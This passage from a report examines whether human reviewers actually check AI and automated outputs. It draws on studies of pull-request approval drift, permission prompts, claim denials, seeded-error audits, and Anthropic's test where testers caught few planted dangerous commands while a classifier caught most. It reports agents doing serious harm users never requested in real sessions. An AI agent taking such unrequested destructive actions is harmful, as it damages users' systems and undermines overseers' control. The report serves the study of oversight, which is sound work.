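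Users may reject plans more often than prompts because a plan gives them more to object to, not because they read plans and ignore prompts. Suppose a user objects to 3% of choices, whether in a prompt or a plan, and rejects any plan containing a choice they object to. If each plan makes 16 independent choices, the user will reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, of plans. The same level of scrutiny could therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures.

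Asking the same people about both kinds of review gives better evidence. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. But that 61% includes developers who did so for only one type of action, and approving harmless actions this way may be sensible. The answers are also self-reports from volunteers.

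Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. They advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the user may just be tired. An overall approval rate averages over these conditions. If three commands in a hundred look dangerous but turn out to be fine, a user who reads only those three would have almost the same record as one who reads nothing.

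Reading a prompt may not help much either. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), prompts show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports the paper analyses, 31 involved approvals of this kind. A user might study every prompt and still approve the harmful ones as readily as the harmless ones, which is rubber-stamping by the definition used here.

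### Do reviewers check less as they gain experience?

A single approval rate is not very informative, but a change in one person's rate could be more useful. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in reviews of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that people can review before they are added to a project. They used public GitHub records from seven months of 2025 to study 11,429 reviews of coding agents' pull requests by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten.

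The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Between the first and second halves of people's reviews, the median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The approval rate rose less between halves, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% did not change.

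Reviewers on GitHub approved in 42% of the last tenth of reviews, so they were still far from approving everything. Most of the other reviews were comments without a verdict rather than rejections. These comments fell from 61% of reviews in the first tenth to 52% in the last, and explicit requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

Yu and colleagues checked whether reviewers had become more lenient with everyone. In the same projects, approval of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, so it seems unlikely that reviewers became more lenient in general. The comparison covers a shared pool of reviewers but does not follow the same individuals over time, and the approval rates for human-written pull requests become very noisy after June.

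The paper considers three explanations:

- **Trust calibration.** Reviewers learned from good experiences that the agents deserved more trust.
- **Workload.** Growing backlogs delayed reviews and pushed people towards approval.
- **Habituation.** Reviewers stopped looking carefully after many uneventful approvals.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation, combined with a growing workload, as the explanation for rising approval rates. Their main reason is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (rank correlation −0.56). They argue that reviewers who had only become more trusting would have approved more but inspected the code as thoroughly as before.

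This argument is weaker than it looks, because reviewers usually comment less on changes they approve. In the extreme case where approvals come with no line comments, the rise in approvals alone would explain nearly the whole fall, cutting the average from 1.01 to 0.81 comments per review even if reviewers treated every other pull request as before.

Better code would also explain both trends and the contrast with human-written pull requests. All four agents in the paper received updates during 2025, and the data contains no direct measure of code quality. Yu and colleagues tried to distinguish the effects of experience and calendar time statistically and found that experience mattered more. But the two are hard to separate because each reviewer's experience grows as the months pass. When each agent was analyzed individually, the rise was clearly distinguishable from zero only for GitHub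 Copilot.

People may not be growing careless specifically about agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in code from 224 organisations, human comments per thousand lines had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 rate for pull requests with detectable AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Some of the rest probably involved AI that left no trace, so the two groups may be more alike than they appear. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests that projects merged without any review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the rate for human-written ones. Reviews of agents' code can become more common while each review becomes less thorough, because a single click counts as a review.

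If habituation changed how reviewers write, an auditor could look for it in their comments. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, September 2026), a follow-up on the same reviewers, measured 10,104 comments for variety of vocabulary, unpredictability of wording, technical detail, and whether they asked for something the author could act on. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but none of the four measures declined steadily with experience, and the average length of a comment hardly changed.

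A model that used embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as numbers, did slightly better. It had to tell whether five consecutive comments came from the later half of a reviewer's comments. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.74, and always answering "later" would score 0.71. The small difference may not reflect habituation, since people's comments also change when the code they review changes. Approval rates also tended to change before the comments' technical detail did, so wording would make a poor early warning.

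### What review times measure

The 13.5 hours in *Habituation at the Gate* include nights, weekends and time spent on other work. A reviewer who opens a pull request after 13 hours and approves it in ten seconds is recorded as taking 13 hours to review it. Yu and colleagues attribute the increase to longer queues, with less time spent on active inspection, but their data does not record inspection time.

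Splitting the review time into stages helps a little. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a software company, separates the wait for a first human review from the time between that review and the final outcome. After the company set a target for AI-assisted output, the second stage took about 20% longer for pull requests labelled as AI-authored than for comparable ones without the label. But that stage includes time spent waiting for replies, so the increase does not show that anyone read the code for longer.

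Short review times can also wrongly suggest that nobody read the code. In a sample of about 110,000 pull requests, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, found that the median time from opening to merging was half a minute for merged Codex pull requests. Codex opens a pull request only after a person approves, so the user may have already read the code in a chat window. Among human-written pull requests, 43% of merges took under ten minutes, and many of the projects were so small that nobody had bookmarked them on GitHub.

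A very short review time is evidence of rubber-stamping when the reviewer had no earlier chance to see the case and could not have read it in that time. For example, internal documents from the American health insurer Cigna, obtained by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, show that its doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program flagged claims whose diagnosis did not match a list of accepted tests and treatments, and doctors signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that denying 50 claims took about ten seconds.

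The 1.2-second figure may depend on how the company's software measured time, but the volume of work supports the same conclusion. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if the doctor did nothing else for eight hours every working day, that would leave about ten seconds per claim. An auditor can use any reviewer's number of verdicts per working day to calculate an upper limit on average reading time, without relying on software timings.

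Former employees also told the reporters that doctors signed these denials without opening patients' files. Cigna called that description incorrect and said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. Members have sued the company, according to The Hospitalist, and Cigna calls the lawsuit "highly questionable".

If the documents are right, the doctors did not examine these claims one by one, but that does not show how many denials were wrong. At least one was, since an independent reviewer later ruled that a patient's $350 vitamin D test had been necessary. Successful appeals would be a poor guide to the total, because Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

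### Rare overrides in Polish job centres

In 2014, Poland's job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could apply for. Counsellors could change the program's choice. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) reports that counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of them had used the option at least once.

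Staff had reasons other than agreement for rarely overriding the program. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites a government evaluation in which 80% of local job centres concluded that the system should be changed and 44% said it was useless in their daily work. *Poland* also reports that most staff lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Every override needed a written justification, and the software showed counsellors a warning that it recorded all changes. An organisation can lower its override rate through such pressures without changing anyone's opinion of the AI. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a later study of the same system, reports that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shape how staff oversee a program.

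Counsellors also influenced the results in a way the override record missed. The program scored 24 answers. It took eight from existing records, and counsellors entered the other 16 after an interview. The list of reasons for not finding work didn't include homelessness, for example, so one counsellor sometimes chose "too much competition" instead. That choice could affect the score, and so the category, without an override. A human share based only on the 0.58% would leave out all of this influence.

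People can influence a decision without judging it carefully. In 2015, 69% of the interviews took at most four minutes, or about 15 seconds for each answer the counsellor had to enter. The time is informative here because the counsellor had to ask the questions during the interview. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors never asked some of the questions. The government decided to scrap the system by the end of 2019, after a ruling by the Constitutional Court and other criticism.

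### When checking less makes sense

Less scrutiny can be reasonable if the AI gets better. If the AI's error rate is *e* and the reviewer catches a fraction *c* of the errors, the fraction of outputs that are wrong and get past the reviewer is *e* × (1 − *c*). Suppose the claims agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1% while the clerk's catch rate falls from 90% to 50%. The number of errors that get through still falls, from 10 to 5 per 1,000 claims.

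If a thorough check costs $5 of the clerk's time and always catches a mistake that would cost $200, it is worth doing only when the error rate is above 2.5%. For a mistake that would cost $100,000, the threshold is 0.005%. A reviewer who relaxes should therefore relax about small claims first. Reviewers may also relax because they have missed most of the AI's mistakes. If an AI makes ten mistakes per hundred outputs, someone who catches only 10% of them will notice one, and may conclude that the AI is very reliable.

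The company that He and colleagues studied is a real-world test of what happens when human review thins out. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the number each reviewer handled roughly doubled.

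The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that people approved without commenting stayed at around half. Over the same period, the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

Yet the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-authored pull request, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The findings are consistent with the company having done more human review than it needed, or with AI reviewers catching what people no longer looked for.

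But many problems never lead to a revert. Developers may repair a faulty change instead of undoing it, a security hole can go unnoticed for years, and code that works correctly can still be hard to maintain. The share of reverts can also fall while their number grows. By the paper's estimate, reverts per developer rose 1.4 times with AI use, while all pull requests rose 1.8 times. And when fewer people read the code, it's less likely that someone will notice a problem and revert the change.

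Measuring how much code is later rewritten can reveal some problems that a count of reverts misses. Popescu and colleagues compared ag.ents' code with human-written code for up to three weeks after it was added to a project, and found that developers changed more of the agents' code. Some of those changes are ordinary development, especially in new projects, but some may be repairs.

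## How strong is automation bias, and how is it measured?

An auditor cannot tell from approval rates and review times why a reviewer agreed with an AI. Experiments can give better evidence of the reason, because researchers know which outputs are wrong and can compare people with and without an automated aid. Most of the evidence on automation bias comes from such experiments.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, for example when the insurer's clerk signs a denial that a photograph in the file contradicts. An error of omission is missing a problem because the automated aid didn't flag it. If the agent is supposed to flag suspicious invoices, the clerk might overlook a forged one because the agent didn't flag it.

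Following an agent's mistake counts as automation bias only if the person had evidence that the agent was wrong, and either did not look at it or gave it too little weight. Suppose the agent judges 95% of claims correctly and the clerk alone would judge 80% correctly. If the clerk has nothing else to go on, he does better to follow the agent, and the 5% of claims he then gets wrong are not evidence of bias.

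### The flight simulator experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students each completed eight short flights in a simple simulator. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

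Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding to them. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail but the gauges and map were always right, so the students could check any instruction with a glance.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
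|---|---|---|
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 missed (41%) | 0.18 missed (3%) |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 3.92 instructions followed (65%) | No instruction to follow |
| 88 with a correct instruction | 83.0 correct responses | 71.9 correct responses |
| All 100 | 88.7 correct responses | 83.7 correct responses |

The report's discussion also says that the aided students were 65% accurate on the unannounced events, but its averages imply 59%. The 41% in the table matches how Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes the published paper.

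The last row shows that the students who had the aid did better overall, even though it caused many errors that the other students did not make. If they had reacted the same way to a less reliable aid, it would have begun to do more harm than good at a failure rate of about 20% of events.

On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, judging 82% of its instructions to be correct when 94% were. They still followed most of the incorrect ones, and those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility followed more of them (a correlation of 0.66). Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" partly because it implies that people trust the machine too much and that training will therefore fix the problem, when errors of omission can have several other causes.

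Professional pilots also made these errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, though they said afterwards that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire without other signs.

In their review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, as the joystick task did in Skitka's simulator. Experts and novices were both affected, and simple practice did not solve the problem. If competing tasks are the main cause, the length of the clerk's queue may matter more than how much he trusts the agent.

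### Why people miss rare errors

Reviewers can also miss errors they are trying to find. In experiments published in 1948, Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images modelled on baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. After a long run of images without a tool, people give up each search sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one.

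If the clerk's misses followed the same pattern, he would catch a smaller share of the agent's errors as the agent improved, although fewer errors in total would get past him. The rising approval of agents' code on GitHub could be partly due to the same effect.

Experimenters usually include far more errors than a good AI system makes, because otherwise they would need thousands of trials. Their results may therefore overstate the share of errors that people catch at work. But people at work may know their material better and have more to lose.

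### Wrong advice in medicine and law

Some of the largest effects come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

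These gaps overstate the harm of wrong advice because they compare it with right advice rather than with no advice. If an inexperienced radiologist working alone would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly, the benefit of right advice would account for about 20 points of the 60-point gap, and the harm of wrong advice for the other 40. A study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, included a baseline without advice and found that wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below it.

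Language models can have a similar effect on doctors who know about the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that gave some physicians advice containing errors and others error-free advice. All had training in AI and could choose whether to use the advice. According to a newsletter by Patel, diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with error-free advice and 14 percentage points lower with the flawed advice. Both groups had AI advice, so the drop shows the effect of the errors, not of "AI exposure" as Patel claims.

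Researchers at Stanford found much less bias in a legal task. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt cases that a court can decide without hearing the defendant. Sixty-six law students each reviewed 12 cases against seven legal requirements, such as whether the debt was too old to collect. Half had an assistant based on a language model, which was wrong in 2% to 13% of cases, depending on the requirement. The assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster. They followed some wrong recommendations on cases that unassisted students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

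The assistant's design may explain much of this. Every recommendation came with quotations or tables from the case file, which the student could see highlighted in the original document. Checking a quoted payment date is quicker than finding one in 55 pages. The students also had 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes per case. The court's own attorneys average about four minutes per case, so automation bias might be stronger in a busy court.

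People can approve too much even without AI, as they did at the same court. In a sample of 92 requests for judgment, all of which the court had granted, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have led to rejection. In an experiment without an unassisted group, researchers could easily have attributed such lapses to automation.

Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which some physicians were given a chatbot's reports. A classifier could not reliably tell their notes from those of physicians without the reports. The paper treats this as strong evidence that the physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's output. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually suggested what the physicians would have written anyway, and an overall comparison could miss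 a few wrong suggestions that they adopted.

People also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians, so the physicians who had it gained very little of the possible benefit. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the topic find algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. An insurer that warned its clerk only about automation bias might therefore make his decisions worse.

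### Confident programmers and silent defects

An AI agent hands over finished work instead of a single suggestion, so its reviewer has more to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a visible defect, which failed the automatic checks and was explained in a comment. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

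The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An auditor would have learned very little by asking these reviewers how sure they were, because their average confidence was almost as high when they failed (4.12 in the first round and 3.94 in the second) as when they succeeded (4.30 and 4.22).

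In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory checks, but much of it could not have exposed the defect. For example, one task was to calculate a member's balance from a list of charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

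In 23 tasks, participants made only generic checks, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In 35, they produced evidence that revealed the defect, but in five of these they did not realise what it meant, and in four more they saw the problem and failed to fix it. All of these reviews would look the same in a log that recorded only that someone ran a test.

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked for signs of good oversight in other data:

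- **Time and typing.** Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. They also spent more of that time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. But fixing a defect takes time too, so the extra minutes are partly a result of finding it.
- **Gaze.** Smart glasses tracked where participants looked. Across the whole group, those who fixed a defect shifted their gaze less often. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, this pattern disappeared or reversed.
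- **Heart rate and breathing.** Neither reliably distinguished success from failure.
- **Self-rated thoroughness.** The same 16 people rated themselves almost a full point more thorough, out of 5, on the task where they succeeded. Someone who has just found a defect has good reason to feel thorough, so this rating may also be partly a result.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

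The experiment does not show how much of the problem was automation bias, because nobody did the tasks without an agent, and participants might have overlooked the same requirements in their own code. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, so skill clearly mattered, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Four of every six outputs were defective, which is far more than most users would expect from a current agent, so detection rates in real use might be even lower because of the low-prevalence effect.

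The checking that failed in this experiment resembles what experienced developers say they do at work. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often treated passing tests as proof that code was correct, and an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. They also skimmed the agent's output for anything odd. When they knew too little to judge, they tended to trust the agent. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

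Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. The interviews cannot show how often the shortcuts let errors through, but someone who relies on test results will miss silent defects.

### Did the advice change the reviewer's mind?

To separate automation bias from lack of skill, researchers can ask for a judgement before showing the advice and then let the person revise it. Two rates matter:

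- The correct switching rate is how often people adopt the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI is right.
- The correct holding rate is how often people keep their own answer when they were right at first and the AI is wrong.

Suppose the insurer's clerk decides 200 claims alone, then sees the agent's recommendation for each and makes a final decision. The agent's recommendation is right on 180 claims, and the clerk's first decision is right on 160.

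| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk right at first | 145 claims | 15 claims: holds on 6, switches on 9 |
| Clerk wrong at first | 35 claims: switches on 28, holds on 7 | 5 claims |

His correct switching rate is 28/35, or 80%, and his correct holding rate is 6/15, or 40%. If he never changes an answer that the agent agrees with, he gets 145 + 28 + 6 = 179 claims right. That is 19 more than he got right alone, but one fewer than the agent.

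An approval log would show only that the clerk overrode 13 recommendations. An auditor who also knew the right answers could work out that he caught 6 of the agent's 20 errors, a catch rate of 30%. His first judgements show that he would have got 5 of the other 14 wrong anyway, which better training in claims might help with. On the remaining 9, he gave up a correct answer after seeing the advice, so those errors may reflect automation bias.

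Even those 9 switches may have been reasonable. The clerk and the agent initially disagreed on 50 claims, and the agent was right on 35 of them. If the clerk couldn't tell when the agent was right, his best policy was to switch every time, which would have given him 180 correct decisions. He had some ability to tell, since he switched on 80% of the claims where the agent was right and 60% of those where it was wrong, but not enough to do better than the agent. If he had switched only when the agent was right, he would have made 195 correct decisions.

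These rates are hard to estimate when the agent is good, because few cases fall in the relevant cell. With only 15 claims there, the 95% confidence interval for the clerk's holding rate runs from about 16% to 68%. Asking people for a first judgement also makes them think about the case, so they may rely on the AI less during the test than in their normal work.

Worledge and colleagues avoided this second problem by comparing assisted and unassisted students on the same cases. They counted over-reliance when an assisted student followed a wrong recommendation on a requirement that an unassisted student had judged correctly. But the two students may differ in skill, so this method is more informative about a group than about any one reviewer.

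Final accuracy alone can hide how people used the advice. On the requirement about the last payment date, the assistant was right in 87% of cases and the assisted students in 88%. The students could have reached 88% by copying nearly every answer, or by catching half of the assistant's mistakes and rejecting about 5 or 6 correct recommendations per 100 cases.

### Remedies and their costs

Requiring people to decide before they see the advice can reduce automation bias as well as measure it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists this method among "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before accepting an answer, and cites evidence that they reduce over-reliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who have already committed to a wrong answer may also be slower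 to accept correct advice.

The main drawback of having people decide before they see the recommendation is that it takes longer. In the court experiment, unassisted students took about 49 seconds per requirement and assisted ones about 37. Students who had to decide first would need the full 49 seconds and then more time to read the recommendation, so the assistant would no longer save any time. An insurer could limit the extra time by hiding the agent's recommendation on a random 5% of claims until the clerk had decided. This would also provide the first judgements needed to calculate the clerk's switching and holding rates.

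Deciding first is harder when the agent's output is a long program, because the reviewer cannot write their own version of every program. The reviewer could instead write down beforehand what the program must do in a few difficult cases, such as a charge followed by a full refund. That would guard against the generic checking in *Looks Fine to Me*, but only for the cases the reviewer thinks of.

Explanations from the AI are less dependable. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. The court assistant's quotations made checking easier, but a fluent paragraph about why a leak counts as slow might not, because the clerk would still have to inspect the evidence to know whether it was true.

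Organisations can also ask reviewers to give reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. But Polish job centres required a written justification only for overriding the program, which made agreeing with it easier. Asking for reasons on a random sample of approvals and overrides would avoid that incentive, though reviewers would have to write more.

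Simple reminders have done little to reduce automation bias. In a second simulator experiment with 144 students, Skitka found no effect from adding the word "Verify" to each instruction, telling students that they must check every instruction, or giving them a co-pilot, who also had arithmetic problems to solve. Students who had automation bias explained to them in advance followed 43% of wrong instructions instead of 64%, but they did not miss fewer unannounced events.

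More specific warnings might work better. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial that started in January 2026 with a planned 50 participants, tests whether physicians accept fewer wrong recommendations if they see the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The signal can help only if it shows lower confidence when the model is wrong. If it shows high confidence in a wrong recommendation, it could make the physician less likely to check.

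## Can planted errors show whether reviewers are really checking?

An organisation can estimate the share of errors a reviewer catches by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real items and measuring the share of them that the reviewer catches. It cannot work out this rate from an approval log alone.

Suppose the insurer plants 40 wrong recommendations among the claims agent's 1,000 real ones, and the clerk catches 12. His catch rate is 30%, but with only 40 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 18% to 45%.

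An auditor can then apply the 30% catch rate to the clerk's 30 reversals of real recommendations. If all 30 were correct, and the clerk catches real errors as often as planted ones, the agent made about 30 / 0.30 = 100 errors, and 70 of them got past him. At the two ends of the interval, the agent made roughly 66 or 166 errors, and 36 or 136 got past him. The test is too small to narrow that range, but it does rule out that the clerk catches nearly every error or that he reverses 3% of claims at random.

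The clerk may also have reversed some recommendations that were right. To measure this kind of mistake, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* advises testers to include items known to be correct. If the clerk wrongly rejects 1% of good recommendations, about 9 of his 30 reversals were mistakes, and the agent made about 70 errors instead of 100. Measuring a rate as low as 1% takes hundreds of correct items, so having a specialist re-examine the 30 reversals would be less work.

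A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a reviewer rarely misses errors. When a reviewer catches every planted error, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is roughly three divided by the number of planted errors. A reviewer who caught all 40 could still be missing about 7% of errors, and would have to catch about 300 in a row to show a miss rate below 1%.

### A dangerous command for 1,053 testers

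Anthropic ran a large test of this kind before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code, and published the results in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous, because only the text had changed.

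The testers caught the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Both blocked 137 of them. The classifier also blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Tester approved | Tester blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 800 | 137 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 110 | 6 | 116 |
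| Total | 910 | 143 | 1,053 |

If a person had reviewed every command in addition to the classifier, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. In a blog post about the results, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got past it.

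Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. The fall among testers is what we would expect if people stop reading after many harmless prompts. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were mostly those who clicked fastest, some of the fall reflects who they were rather than fatigue. Randomizing the position of the dangerous prompt would help rule this out, but Anthropic does not say whether it did.

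The 13.6% figure may not apply to developers working on their own projects. The testers did not know the code, so they may have had trouble judging what a command would destroy. They also had little to lose, and approving a risky command in a disposable environment can even be reasonable. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know that someone is evaluating them, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than a subtle one.

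With one planted item per person, the test also can't show how often any individual reads the prompts. The result could mean that one tester in seven read every prompt and the others read none, or that everyone read about a seventh of the prompts. An employer would respond differently to these two situations, but would need to plant many items per person to tell them apart.

Anthropic's comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Auto mode clearly doesn't block everything, since only about 10% of sessions since mid-May at Gusto, an Anthropic customer, included a block. But that figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were needed.

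Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results in its announcement that it would switch users to that product. The announcement does not list the commands. Still, these limits probably affect the size of the gap rather than its direction, because the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match the classifier. The gap may be smaller, or even reversed, for commands that look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the project.

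### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and only from accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for how much harm the agent had done, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A harm score of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a company's working database.

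Among sessions in which a person approved the actions, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Sessions with manual approval also had higher rates at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are rates among flagged sessions, so they depend on what gets flagged. Suppose there are 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 auto mode sessions, and 63 of each contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates will be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both kinds of review let through the same amount of harm. An outsider would need to know what share of each kind of session was flagged to check for this, and Anthropic does not give those shares.

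Users also chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database may have kept manual approval because mistakes there are serious, and those sessions would contain more serious harm under any kind of review. A fairer comparison would assign modes at random, or at least match sessions by the type of work and the systems the agent could reach. The real sessions had real stakes, which the experiment lacked, but the experiment is better evidence about what caused the difference.

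### Fake guns in real luggage

Airports routinely plant errors to test their security officers. Software called threat image projection adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the officer notices. Many countries require it. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again.

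Officers usually detect the projected threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports a hit rate of 88% at one European airport. Fifty-one officers there rated 600 of the projected images and judged 34% unrealistic, either because the object was in an impossible position, such as passing through the heel of a shoe, or because no terrorist would have put it there. They judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the object was projected onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it was projected onto a bag.

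Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how well officers detect real threats. As a rough check, if officers spotted every unrealistic image, their hit rate on the rest would be (88 − 34) / 66, or about 82%, so the unrealistic images cannot account for a very large error. The hit rate is a reasonable way to compare officers, because those who do better on projected images also do better on a separate certification test.

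Physical tests have given much worse results. Fortune (2015) reports that undercover US government testers got weapons and explosives past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off a metal detector, but the officers who searched him missed the fake explosive taped to his back. These results are not directly comparable with the 88%, because the testers were in another country and were trying to beat the whole checkpoint, including the body search. But someone who knew only the hit rate on projected images could easily overestimate how hard it is to get a weapon onto a plane. Similarly, the insurer's clerk could be good at spotting a wrong number in a file and poor at noticing that the agent never requested an important document.

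Covert tests can be flawed. In 2015, the agency that runs US airport security found deficiencies in its own covert testing process, according to GAO, the US government's audit office.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

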